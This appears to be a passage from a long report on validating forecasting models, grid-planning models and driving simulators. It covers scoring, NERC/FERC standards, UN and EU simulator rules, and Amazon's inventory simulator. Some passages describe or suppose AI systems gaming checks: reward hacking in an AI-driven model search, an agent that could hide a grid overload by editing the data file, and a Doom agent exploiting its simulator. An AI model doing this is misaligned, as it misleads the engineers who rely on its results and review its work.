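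The hub combined the submissions into an ensemble, which for most of this period was the median of the models' predictions. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) found that the ensemble gave the most consistently accurate forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. Only two-thirds of the 27 individual models evaluated beat a simple baseline that extended the latest figure into the future. Forecast errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as those one week ahead.

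Case forecasts failed when officials most needed a warning. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, researchers from the CDC, the hub and several forecasting groups examined 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Ranges that should have contained 95 per cent of outcomes contained fewer than half during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. The ensemble did better than most of its members, but because it took the median of their forecasts, it couldn't predict a turn that nearly all of them missed. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) finds correlated errors among COVID-19 forecasting models and proposes building ensembles from models that make different mistakes, even if some are less accurate individually.

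Public scoring also records failures that a developer might otherwise not report. InfluPaint is an AI model that forecasts influenza by filling in the missing part of an image of the season. In the CDC's live influenza challenge in 2023–24, it ranked 24th out of 27, and its 90 per cent ranges contained the outcome only 72 per cent of the time, according to *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026). Its developers then improved it, and it was among the best the following season.

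The CDC pays for much of this system. In 2023 it announced about $260 million over five years for a national network of outbreak-modelling groups, including the Massachusetts laboratory. The influenza hub was still running at the end of May 2026, when CDC (2026) published forecasts from more than two dozen models. One came from Google and another from the CDC's own forecasting centre, so the agency enters a contest it also organizes. The forecasts are public, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. Other US hubs cover COVID-19, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) and the spread of new coronavirus variants. Their dependence on one agency is still a weakness, because a budget cut could end both the forecasts and the tests of them.

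### Forecasting models written by AI

AI systems now write forecasting models as well as run them. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a forecasting program. A search procedure chooses which versions to develop further based on their scores on past data. For each week of the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, the system selected a program using data from the preceding six weeks. Its average error score was 26, compared with 29 for the hub's ensemble.

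Aygün and colleagues ran that comparison after the season, and it gave their programs an unfair advantage. Hospitals often correct their reports for weeks. The hub's forecasters had to use the figures available at the time, while Google's programs used corrected ones. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much officials later revised the last available figure:

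| Later revision of the latest figure | Google's error as a share of the hub ensemble's |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | 100% |
| 1–5% | 92% |
| 5–10% | 95% |
| 10–25% | 90% |
| More than 25% | 69% |
| All forecasts | 89% |

Google's advantage disappeared where officials had hardly changed the data. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total gain. Bracher and Funk attribute nearly all of the 11 per cent improvement to the corrected data, though they find it impressive that the programs matched the ensemble. They could trace the error because Google gave them its forecasts and data.

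Google then entered a revised system in the live hubs, where nobody could use later corrections. In the 2025–26 season, its ensemble of AI-written models topped the leaderboards for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, as Bracher and Funk confirm. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ensemble consistently matched or beat the CDC's ensembles. The paper's tests on past data also showed that scoring errors on a logarithmic scale prevented reward hacking by the search. An automated judge checked that programs meant to follow an epidemiological theory actually did.

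Weekly scoring works for these programs because the outcomes are known within a month, but it can't check AI-written scenario studies the same way. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that reviews the literature, builds an epidemic simulation and writes a paper, for about $1.57 per study. Its developers had AI judges and human experts assess the papers. A health ministry could order a thousand such studies for less than $2,000, but it would still need people to check their assumptions before it acted on the one with the most attractive results.

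## Models of the electric grid

Grid engineers can check their models against events whenever lightning strikes a line or a large power plant fails, so they can find errors much sooner than climate modellers. Yet in ten disturbances on North American grids since 2016, solar plants, wind farms and batteries cut their output by a total of nearly 15,000 megawatts (MW) without warning. Planning studies had not predicted these events. The models that plant owners had supplied for the studies often didn't match how the plants behaved.

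### How engineers decide whether a plant may connect

A developer who wants to connect a solar farm to the US grid applies to a transmission planner, usually a utility or a regional grid operator such as PJM, which covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The engineers there can't cause a blackout to see how the new plant copes, so they simulate one:

1. The developer sends files that describe the plant's equipment, its controls and their settings.
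2. The engineers add the plant to a model of the surrounding grid, which they and their neighbours have assembled from similar files for other plants.
3. They simulate faults, such as a short circuit on a nearby line, and calculate how voltage, frequency and each plant's output change over the next few seconds.
4. If the simulated grid recovers, the plant passes this part of the study. Otherwise the engineers look for new equipment or different settings that would fix the problem, and run the simulation again.

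The grid model has hundreds of builders. In 2024, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards under FERC's supervision, asked plant owners for basic facts about their equipment. NERC (2025) reports that several owners relied entirely on manufacturers or consultants for the answers. These owners are responsible for models that someone else built and that they may not understand.

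### What an inverter's software controls

Coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants have heavy generators that rotate in step with the grid. Their momentum slows any change in frequency before a controller has time to act. Because physics made a generator's response predictable, its manufacturer could design it and leave the wider system to grid engineers. MRO, which enforces NERC's standards in the north-central United States, explains that this division of labour stopped working with inverters.

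An inverter is an electronic device that turns direct current from solar panels or batteries into the grid's alternating current. Many wind turbines use one too. Its software measures the grid's voltage within milliseconds and sets how much current to supply. The software's settings determine whether a plant supports the grid through a short circuit, briefly stops supplying power, or disconnects. According to FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026), some owners haven't configured their plants to support voltage and frequency during a disturbance.

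Part of the problem is in the plants. About two-thirds of the protection settings that owners reported in 2024 didn't use the inverters' full ability to stay connected. A year earlier, NERC (2023) found about 5,200 MW of plants with protection set to trip within the range of voltages and frequencies where its standard prohibits disconnecting. A stricter standard began to apply on 1 October 2026, but older plants have to show that they meet it in operation only as monitoring equipment becomes available, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP September 2026 Update Letter* (2026).

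An owner can make the grid sturdier by improving a plant's settings but forget to update the plant's file, which leaves the model wrong. These errors matter more as more plants with inverters connect to the grid. MRO reports that such plants make up 83 per cent of the projects waiting to connect to two large grids in the middle of the country.

### What NERC found in 150 plants' settings

In June 2024, NERC sent power plant owners a worksheet to report how they had configured their plants and what they had entered in their models. NERC expected them to have this information readily available, but so few replied that it extended the deadline from 2 September to 1 November.

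NERC compared the settings that owners reported from the field for 150 plants with the files the owners had supplied and with the shared model of the whole interconnection, the large region in which all generators run in sync. The table shows the share of values that matched.

| Setting | Field and owner's file | Owner's file and shared model | Field and shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency response on or off | 87% | 84% | 87% |
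| Size of the cut in output when frequency is high | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Size of the rise in output when frequency is low | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Low-frequency deviation the plant ignores | 42% | 68% | 35% |
| High-frequency deviation the plant ignores | 40% | 70% | 33% |
| Voltage at which low-voltage mode starts | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| Voltage at which high-voltage mode starts | 52% | 66% | 37% |

The shared model usually showed correctly whether a plant responds to frequency, but it usually misrepresented how the plant responds. Most settings were already wrong in the plant owner's file before a transmission planner received it. More errors were added between that file and the shared model. For the cut in output at high frequency, fewer than half of the owners' files matched the shared model.

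These comparisons are verification because they check a model against a description of the plant. NERC counted matching values but didn't report how far apart the others were, so some differences may be harmless. It also took the field settings from the owners' worksheets, and an owner who struggled to find the right number may have entered a wrong one, so a mismatch means that either the model or the worksheet was wrong.

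NERC also reported in its May 2025 alert, *Essential Actions to Industry*, that it couldn't reproduce the disturbances in simulations even after they had happened. Wrong settings may not be the only reason, since a model can leave out a control or protection function that the plant has.

### From one wrong setting to a wrong decision

The setting that matched in only 30 per cent of cases is the down droop gain. It controls how sharply a plant cuts its output when the grid has too much power and the frequency rises above the normal 60 hertz (Hz). If a plant produces $P$ megawatts, it should reduce its output by

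$$\Delta P=P\,D\,\frac{f-60-b}{60},$$

where $D$ is the gain, $f$ is the grid's frequency and $b$ is the deviation the plant ignores.

Suppose a consultant sets a solar farm's gain to 20 and enters 20 in the model file. Two years later, a technician installs new inverter software, which resets the gain to a factory value of 5. Nobody changes the file. In its alert, NERC tells owners to guard against such resets.

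Suppose the same thing has happened throughout a region where solar farms produce 5,000 MW and ignore deviations of up to 0.036 Hz. The region exports 500 MW over a single line. A transmission planner simulates the loss of that line, which leaves the region with 500 MW of excess generation. In this simplified example, only the solar farms respond, so the frequency rises until they have cut their output by 500 MW.

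| | Shared model | Actual plants |
|---|---|---|
| Down droop gain | 20 | 5 |
| Frequency after the line fails | 60.34 Hz | 61.24 Hz |
| Largest export the region can lose without exceeding 61 Hz | About 1,600 MW | About 400 MW |

Suppose 1,500 MW of the solar farms are set to disconnect above 61 Hz. The simulation shows a harmless rise in frequency and no disconnections, but in the real region all of these farms disconnect. The surplus of 500 MW becomes a shortage of 1,000 MW, and the operator has to cut off customers. The engineers have seen only the simulation, so they conclude that the region has room for more solar power and let another 300 MW connect.

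A sudden loss of demand also pushes the frequency up. Several large data centres disconnected after a disturbance in July 2024, and the grid lost 1,500 MW of demand.

An optimizer would make this error worse. Engineers who compare a few options by hand may leave a margin for what they don't know, but a search set to fit in as much solar power as possible would raise exports to the model's limit of 1,600 MW, four times what the plants can handle. If it could choose among regions, it would favour those whose files overstate how well the plants respond. This can happen even if no one games the system the way JPMorgan's traders did in California, because the search treats the files as accurate.

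### The standards FERC approved in February 2026

On 19 February 2026, FERC approved a group of NERC standards on data and models. Three of them cover the path from a plant's settings to the shared model:

| Standard | Who has to do what | When |
|---|---|---|
| MOD-026-2 | Owners supply tested models of their plants, and transmission planners accept or reject them | In effect since 1 April 2026, with most duties binding from 1 April 2029 |
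| MOD-032-2 | Planners specify the data they need for the shared model, and owners and utilities send it | 1 April 2028, with some data on small plants deferred to 2031 |
| MOD-033-3 | Planning coordinators, which oversee the plans for a wider area, compare the assembled model with the real grid at least every 24 months | In effect since 1 April 2026 |

ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP April 2026 Update Letter* (2026) confirms the start of the first and third standards. NAES, a power plant services company, gives the later dates for MOD-026-2, and Herdic's *MOD-032* gives them for the data standard.

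FERC also approved industry-wide definitions of verification and validation. Validation has its usual meaning of comparing a model with measurements. Verification means checking the model's structure and settings against documents about the plant. This check can miss the solar farm's factory reset if the documents are as old as the model file.

Under the previous standards, an owner mainly had to show that the model reproduced the plant's response in a test or a disturbance. GE Vernova, which makes generators and sells model testing, explains that owners must now also show that the model's settings represent the equipment on site. Without this requirement, a model could reproduce the response with settings that didn't represent the equipment, much as two climate models can match the same record for different reasons. The old tests didn't cover most of the settings in an inverter plant, according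 to NERC's *Implementation Plan* (2025).

Under the August draft of the plant standard, NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), the owner checks the model against a staged test or a real disturbance and sends the results to the transmission planner, which has 90 days to accept the model or explain what is wrong with it. The owner then has another 90 days to correct or defend it. After that, the owner repeats the work every ten years, or within 180 days of a change to hardware, software or settings that alters how the plant responds.

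Plant owners build and validate their own models, and the transmission planner reviews the documentation. A new setting can be in use for 180 days before the planner receives the updated model file, and the planner then has another 90 days to review it. A study could therefore use the wrong value for up to nine months without anyone breaking the rule. In its 2025 alert, NERC urged owners to check the model before they change the plant, which would avoid the delay, but that kind of alert carries no penalty.

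The comparison made every 24 months is more independent, because someone other than the plant's owner compares the model with measurements. One part compares ordinary power flows, and the other uses a "dynamic local event", which Clifford (2020) describes in *Dynamic Model Validation* as any disturbance that produces a measurable, short-lived response. A mild event can meet this requirement and still leave most protection settings untested.

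Clifford explained to PJM's members that an earlier version of the standard already required such comparisons. The requirement didn't prevent later disturbances, including those from 2020 to 2024, which account for about 10,000 MW. The new draft, NERC's *Steady-State and Dynamic System Model Validation* (2025), explicitly includes inverter plants in the comparison, even small ones that don't have to register with NERC. But it lets each planning coordinator write its own guidelines on how large a difference is unacceptable, so two regions could judge the same error differently.

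### Penalties, and who escapes them

The maximum civil penalty is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. NERC's *Violation Risk Factor and Violation Severity Level Justifications* (2022) explains that the starting point for a fine depends on two ratings, one for how much risk the requirement addresses and one for how badly the company broke it.

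In the 2025 draft, the second rating depends on how late a model is or how many required items are missing. An owner who sends a complete model 271 days late commits a severe violation. None of the ratings depends on how far the model's behaviour differs from the plant's, so owners have more incentive to be punctual than accurate. The transmission planner can reject a bad model, and the owner must then respond, but can do so by giving technical reasons for keeping it.

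Past enforcement has sometimes been lenient. In January 2008, Idaho Power self-reported that it had installed a stabilizer on a generating unit without updating the unit's model. The regional body found no serious risk and the penalty was zero, according to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*. The unit was small, and the company had tested the rest of the model two years earlier. A harsh fine might also have discouraged other companies from coming forward. Texas RE's *Upcoming Changes to MOD-026 and MOD-027* says that inverter models that don't match real behaviour are among the enforcement priorities for 2026.

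The plant standard applies to owners and planners but not to manufacturers, who often know the most about an inverter's software. NERC can only advise owners to require model support in their purchase contracts. The five largest manufacturers account for 83 per cent of the capacity in NERC's survey, so one manufacturer's incorrect default could affect plants across the continent.

The companies that must follow the plant standard also vote on it. The standard received 34 per cent approval in its first ballot, according to NERC's *Verifications of Models and Data for Generators* (2025), and 83 per cent after revisions, according to IESO's *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2025).

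### Open generic models and closed manufacturers' models

An owner can describe an inverter plant with a standard library model or the manufacturer's own model. The library model uses published equations already built into the main simulation programs, and the owner fills in the settings. Anyone with the file can read the model. The manufacturer's model, which the industry calls user-defined, is code written for one product. It can represent that product's controls more closely, but manufacturers often supply it compiled, so engineers can run it but can't read it.

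NERC recommends using both. It considers library models good enough for the shared model of a whole interconnection, but wants product-specific ones for detailed local studies, including those that decide whether a plant may connect. Only 7 per cent of owners submit both, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Warns Many Inverters' Information Not Up to Date*. ESIG's *i2x September Meeting Presentations* (2025) describes a plan by MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest, to require four versions of each plant's model from 2026. Engineers can check the versions for disagreements, but this would not reveal a wrong setting that all four share.

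FERC is also concerned that simulations containing closed models may fail to reach a solution, according to NERC's (2025) plan for introducing the data standard. An engineer who can't read the code may not be able to tell which of a hundred models caused the failure. Under MOD-032-2, each transmission planner decides whether to accept user-defined models and, if so, must specify what makes one usable. NERC will also keep a list of unacceptable models, but an owner can still submit a listed model with a technical justification.

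Florida solved a similar problem by sending experts to read the code of secret hurricane models. Grid planners mostly test models from outside, by simulating a fault and comparing the model's response with measurements from the real inverter. This checks the model's accuracy only for the faults they test.

The sharpest dispute at FERC concerned the most detailed kind of grid model, the electromagnetic transient (EMT) model. An EMT model simulates each of the current's three phases separately, while conventional models average their behaviour. This takes far more computing but can reveal fast interactions between inverters that averaging hides. The new standard requires EMT models for many inverter-based plants, but exempts older plants if the manufacturer no longer supports an EMT model.

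Six grid operators, including PJM and MISO, asked FERC to remove the exemption. They argued that it would leave transmission planners to find models for plants they don't own and can't access, and that manufacturers would have less reason to keep their models up to date. They also objected that "older" includes some plants that haven't been built yet, because the exemption covers any plant that starts operating before the standard takes effect. NERC replied that an owner without the manufacturer's help would have to deliberately stress the plant to learn how it responds, which is expensive and could endanger the grid. Engineers could instead use a generic EMT model with settings from a similar plant.

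FERC sided with NERC and kept the exemption, though owners must document that the manufacturer no longer provides support. NERC has a good argument about the stress tests, but its substitute is weaker, because two plants with the same inverters can have different settings, and settings were the most common source of error in the 150 plants' models.

### AI for the paperwork, and AI that searches

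According to *Automate Grid Planning with Agentic AI* (Gao, Xavier and Qiu, 2026), US projects totaling more than 2,060 gigawatts were waiting to connect to the grid at the end of 2025. A project takes about five years from request to operation, and roughly seven in ten drop out. Grid operators therefore have a strong reason to automate the studies that connection requests require.

In April 2025, PJM (2025) announced a multiyear collaboration with Google and Tapestry, a project of Google's parent company Alphabet, to process applications faster. The first tool, HyperQ, reads applications of up to 6,000 pages and flags missing or faulty items in minutes, according to a Latitude Media article sponsored by Google. It checks items such as proof of land ownership, company letterhead and handwritten signatures. It doesn't choose where plants should go or simulate faults. If it makes a mistake,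 a developer might lose time or an engineer might receive an incomplete file.

NERC found the mismatched settings by comparing entries in different documents. Software that reads thousands of pages could make the same comparison for every new plant before its file enters the shared model. This simple check could improve the grid model more than a more sophisticated use of the software.

Tapestry is also working on a unified model of PJM's grid that includes data on weather and equipment condition. That would make a technology company one of the builders of the model used to decide who may connect to the grid.

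At FERC's software conference on 8 July 2026, three researchers from Argonne National Laboratory presented an agent that comes closer to a planner. An engineer describes a problem in ordinary language, and a language model writes code that operates Argonne's existing program for unit commitment, the choice of which power plants to run in each hour. When the results show a problem, the agent proposes several remedies, simulates them in parallel and writes a report for a person to review.

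| Tool | Status | Does it search over a grid model? |
|---|---|---|
| HyperQ at PJM | Rollout announced | No, it checks applications |
| Tapestry's unified model for PJM | In development | No automated search announced |
| Tapestry's planning tool in Chile | In use, according to Google's article | It simulates up to twenty years of hourly operation, and people compare the options |
| Argonne's agent | Demonstrated, with public release to follow | Yes, it proposes remedies and simulates them |

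Gao and colleagues left the calculations to the conventional program. They argue that a language model is too unreliable to solve the equations itself, and that the industry wouldn't accept an answer from a black box. An engineer can read the agent's code, and the system logs every step, so an auditor could rerun the study and see exactly what the agent tried.

But the conventional program solves whatever problem the data describe, and the agent can add, change and delete entries in those data. It needs this ability to test a new line or a retired plant, but it could also make an overload disappear by raising a line's limit in the file. A reviewer would have to compare the data before and after the agent's changes, as well as read the report. Gao and colleagues haven't yet run a fair test of the agent against human experts.

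The program in the demonstration schedules plants and doesn't simulate what happens in the seconds after a short circuit, so an incorrect droop gain for an inverter can't affect its results. Argonne plans to connect the agent to a program that does simulate such events. The agent could then try many more remedies than an engineer would, on a model whose settings often differ from those in the plants. Its log would accurately record every simulation, including those that used a gain of 20 for a solar farm whose actual gain is 5. Before approving the winning remedy, an engineer could ask the owners of the few plants it depends on to read the settings from their equipment, and then rerun that simulation with those settings.

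## Simulators for self-driving vehicles and warehouses

A self-driving car company usually builds its own simulator, whereas grid engineers depend on model files from hundreds of other companies. The company trains its driving software in the simulator and uses the same simulator to help judge whether the software is safe. Amazon does much the same with the models behind its inventory orders and warehouse robots.

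### Who builds learned world models, and from what

Zhang and colleagues name Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent among the leading builders, along with the younger companies World Labs, AMI Labs and Odyssey. Their co-author Fei-Fei Li runs World Labs. Several of these companies' products turn text or pictures into scenes that a user can explore. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 could do this in real time when it came out in 2025, but objects began to shift or vanish after a few minutes.

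A world model must learn what a planner's actions will do from records that pair actions with results, such as the pressure on a brake pedal and what the car's cameras recorded next. Web videos of cars braking don't include the pedal pressure. Companies that operate large fleets collect these paired records every day, and Zhang and colleagues worry that this will leave a few of them in control of the best simulators.

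The shortage may matter less for simple tasks. In 2025, Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video, then taught it the effects of actions with less than 62 hours of robot recordings. That was enough for a robot arm to pick up and place objects in laboratories it hadn't seen. But the robot recordings show an arm working at a table, so they include no examples of road hazards such as a skidding truck.

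Some of the material is open to outsiders:

| Resource | Released by | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset | Waymo | About 570 hours of recorded traffic, for non-commercial use |
| Physical AI driving dataset | Nvidia | About 1,700 hours of driving in 25 countries |
| Open X-Embodiment | Google DeepMind and university laboratories | More than a million recorded robot movements |
| Cosmos | Nvidia | Code and trained models that predict and generate video |

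By February 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had reported nearly 200 million driverless miles, or about ten million hours at an average of 20 miles an hour. An outsider could build a simulator from the open data, but Waymo would have far more records of rare events to test its own against.

### How a simulator responds to the car

The simplest driving simulator replays a recorded drive. The other cars repeat their recorded movements, so if the tested car brakes earlier than the original did, the car behind may drive through it. Engineers call this open-loop testing, and they call it closed-loop testing when the simulated traffic reacts to the tested car.

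Waabi, a Canadian company that develops self-driving trucks, makes closed-loop scenes out of recordings. Ze Yang and colleagues at Waabi and the University of Toronto described one version, *UniSim*, in 2023:

1. A vehicle records a stretch of road with cameras and lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances.
2. A neural network separates the fixed background from the moving objects and learns the shape and appearance of each.
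3. Engineers move, add or remove objects. They might make a parked car pull out, for example.
4. The simulator renders what the sensors would detect from the vehicle's current position, and the driving software chooses an action.
5. The simulator moves the vehicle and the traffic, then returns to step 4.

In February 2026, Waymo announced a different kind of simulator, the Waymo World Model, which it adapted from Genie 3. It generates camera and lidar data together. Engineers can control it by giving driving commands, rearranging the road and traffic, or typing a request for snow or darkness. Because Genie 3 learned from a wide range of video, the simulator can produce scenes Waymo's cars have never recorded. The company's examples include a tornado and an elephant in the road.

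Rare scenes, such as an elephant in the road, are a good reason to have a simulator, but they are also the hardest to validate. Waymo can check whether its car stops for a simulated elephant, but it would need a lidar recording of a real one to check whether the simulated lidar signal is accurate.

### Measuring realism

Engineers can compare a simulator with the world by looking at the images, what the driving software detects in them, how other road users behave, or where the vehicle ends up. Convincing images alone are weak evidence that a simulator is accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that older video benchmarks such as VBench score visual quality and smoothness without testing whether a scene obeys the laws of physics.

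Waymo runs a public contest for simulated traffic, which Nico Montali and colleagues described in 2023. Contestants receive about one second of a recorded scene and produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds. The organizers score these versions by how much probability they gave to what really happened. If a real car slowed to 12 metres per second and 8 of its 32 simulated counterparts had about that speed, the estimated probability is roughly a quarter. The score also covers acceleration, distance to other vehicles, collisions and leaving the road.

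The contest rewards realistic variety, so a model can't do well by predicting the same average driver every time. But a driver who runs a red light at one junction in ten thousand barely affects the score, so a simulator that leaves out such drivers could still rank near the top.

In 2025, Waabi reported that its simulator was 99.7 per cent realistic, after comparing the movements of real trucks with those of their digital copies. An error of 0.3 per cent is roughly 10 centimetres over 30 metres, which is about a second of motorway driving. That is impressive for an ordinary drive, but it doesn't show how closely the simulator would match a truck that jackknifes. Companies are unlikely to stage many jackknifes to test this.

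### How much of the safety evidence comes from simulation

Companies simulate so much because deaths are rare per mile. If a fleet has $\lambda$ fatal accidents per mile on average, its chance of driving $n$ miles without one is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND worked through this problem in 2016. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a fleet is no worse, it must drive

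$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

without a death. New software restarts the count, strictly speaking, because the old miles belong to a different driver.

In 2021, Waymo published its own test of its driving software, using crash reconstructions it had built. John Scanlon and colleagues at the company reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 per cent of collisions when it replaced the other driver.

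Four years later, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, also mostly at Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles on public roads with those of human drivers, and reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo did this analysis too, but it has to report crashes to the government, so outsiders can check much of the count. Waymo has driven far more miles in simulation (billions) than on roads, but that ratio doesn't measure how much its safety case depends on simulation. The case probably depends on simulation most for a new city or a new version of the software, where the road record is short.

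### Training and testing in the same flawed simulator

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain. Suppose a car can see 50 metres ahead, reacts in half a second, and earns a higher score for finishing its trips sooner. From a speed of $v$ metres per second, it stops in

$$d=0.5v+\frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

metres, where $\mu$ measures the tyres' grip and $g$ is 9.81. The simulator uses a wet-road grip of 0.7, but the real road is worn and has a grip of 0.4. Training pushes the speed up until the simulated car can only just stop in the distance it can see.

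| | In the simulator | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Speed the policy has learned | 83 km/h | 83 km/h |
| Distance needed to stop | 50 m | 79 m |
| Speed on reaching an obstacle 50 m ahead | 0 km/h | 54 km/h |

With the right value for grip, the policy would have settled at about 65 km/h. Testing the policy in the same simulator can't expose the mistake, because every test scene uses the same wrong value. A second simulator would help only if its builder had measured grip separately.

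Stanford Law School's *World Foundation Models and the Oversight of Physical AI* describes a similar weakness in safety systems that run alongside a robot's controller. If a pallet blocks the camera that both use, the safety system may approve the controller's mistake.

If a simulator has the wrong value for tyre grip on wet roads, a braking test on a wet track would reveal the error in an afternoon. Errors in how it models other drivers are harder to find. If simulated drivers always brake for a car that forces its way into their lane, the driving policy will learn to force its way in, and track tests can't measure how often real drivers would give way.

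Training on records of careful driving can also make a learned simulator inaccurate. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes knowing that poor visibility goes with more collisions from knowing how a drop in visibility affects safety. Human drivers tend to slow down in fog, so a model trained on their trips has few examples of fast driving in fog and little basis for predicting the result when a planner tries it.

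### What the United Nations rules require of a simulator

In June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers' main duties are to run an audited safety management system, show that their test methods (including any simulation) are credible, and monitor their vehicles after sale. The automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

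The rules rely more on these duties than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Elliot London writes in *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement* that a manufacturer must describe where its simulator applies, its assumptions, limitations and sources of uncertainty, and explain any differences between simulated and real results. London adds that the rules set no single minimum level of realism for all simulators, but the quality must match the risk. London works for rFpro, which sells driving simulators and benefits if manufacturers have to use them.

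The European Union's own law on driverless vehicles, on EUR-Lex, sets out this kind of credibility assessment in more detail. The manufacturer writes a "simulation handbook", which must cover:

- what the simulator is for, and which version produced each result;
- where the data came from, and how engineers calibrated the model to them;
- tests of the code, including a wide search for inputs that make the simulator behave unrealistically;
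- which inputs affect the results most;
- how the results compare with real measurements;
- how uncertain the results are, and what safety margin the manufacturer adds for that.

To compare the simulator with reality, the manufacturer might check when the real and simulated cars detect a pedestrian or start to brake. It defines the scenarios and justifies how large a difference is acceptable. A government approval authority reviews the handbook and may carry out physical tests of the complete simulator, but the law doesn't require those tests. The car itself must pass physical tests, such as avoiding a stationary pedestrian who comes into view when the vehicle ahead swerves.

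One clause requires the manufacturer to choose enough scenarios for the comparison to ensure that the simulator performs "in the same manner" in scenarios outside the validated ones. No finite set of tests can guarantee that. An authority could get better evidence by asking the manufacturer to repeat, on a track, a sample of the manoeuvres that scored best in the simulator.

The authority's check may also be a simulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes an explanation of the draft UN regulation that the European Commission proposed in April. Under that explanation, an assessor can confirm a manufacturer's claims with virtual tests within the simulator's scope. The assessor may choose the scenarios, but one who tested a wet road in the simulator from the skidding example would get the manufacturer's wrong answer again.

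Type approval has failed in a similar way before. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions while it was running. Researchers at West Virginia University found the excess pollution in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

After approval, EU law requires manufacturers to report serious collisions without delay and to show once a year that their vehicles perform consistently with the assessment before sale. These checks can expose a bad simulator, but other road users bear the risk until they do. The EU has also limited registrations to 1,500 a year for each driverless type, which limits the number of vehicles at risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) opens the way to lifting that limit, starting with cars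 that park themselves at up to 30 km/h. The approval authority sets the pass marks for those cars.

### Where the rules stand, and how the United States differs

The forum adopted two versions of the rules because countries approve cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where a government authority approves each type of vehicle and other members recognise the approval. The regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, because the UN notified member countries on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). It fails if more than a fifth of them object.

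The other version, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. A country that supports it is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of it. If the country decides that it can't, it only has to explain why in writing, according to the *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) from the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

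Experts are still working out how to apply both texts. Papers from their October meetings, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, include a British list of requirements that have no matching assessment. Japan raised the concern that if a driving system consists of a single AI model, investigators may be unable to tell which part of the model's reasoning caused a crash. British officials also discussed approving a driving system separately from the car. An authority could then audit a supplier's system once for several carmakers, but the supplier might withhold information from those carmakers.

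NHTSA mostly acts after vehicles are on the road, by investigating defects and enforcing recalls. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organization, told the agency that without independent assessment, a manufacturer's safety case could become an unreviewed self-assessment. It also asked for reports of the miles each system drives, because crash counts alone are not enough to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA is updating its guidance on automated driving, including advice on safety cases and testing methods, but the guidance is voluntary and the comment period runs until July 2027.

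In late 2025, the Austin school district in Texas reported that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its stopped school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem. The district had video from cameras on its own buses, so the evidence didn't depend on Waymo. NHTSA investigated, and Waymo issued a recall. The case doesn't establish that a simulator was at fault.

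### How Amazon learns to order stock

*Deep Inventory Management* (2022), by Dhruv Madeka, Kari Torkkola and colleagues at Amazon, describes a simulator for the company's stock-ordering system. It is much easier to understand than a simulator of a street full of drivers. Every week, a policy decides how many units of each product to buy. Amazon loses sales if it buys too few, and ties up money and shelf space in unsold goods if it buys too many.

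The simulator replays past demand, prices and delivery times, but with the new policy's orders. If customers wanted 80 kettles in a certain week and the new policy would have had 60 in stock, the simulator sells 60 and counts 20 lost sales. In the simplest form, with stock $I_t$ at the start of a week, deliveries $A_t$ and demand $D_t$, the next week begins with

$$I_{t+1}=\max(I_t+A_t-D_t,\,0).$$

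Since this is ordinary arithmetic, a computer can work out how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would have changed the total profit. Training repeats this over many products and adjusts the parameters each time.

The replay is valid only if the company's orders don't affect demand, prices or delivery times, which is a reasonable approximation for a single kettle. Under this assumption, Madeka and colleagues prove that learning a policy reduces to ordinary supervised learning, and a simulated policy can't steer into conditions that exist only in the simulator, the way the Doom agent did.

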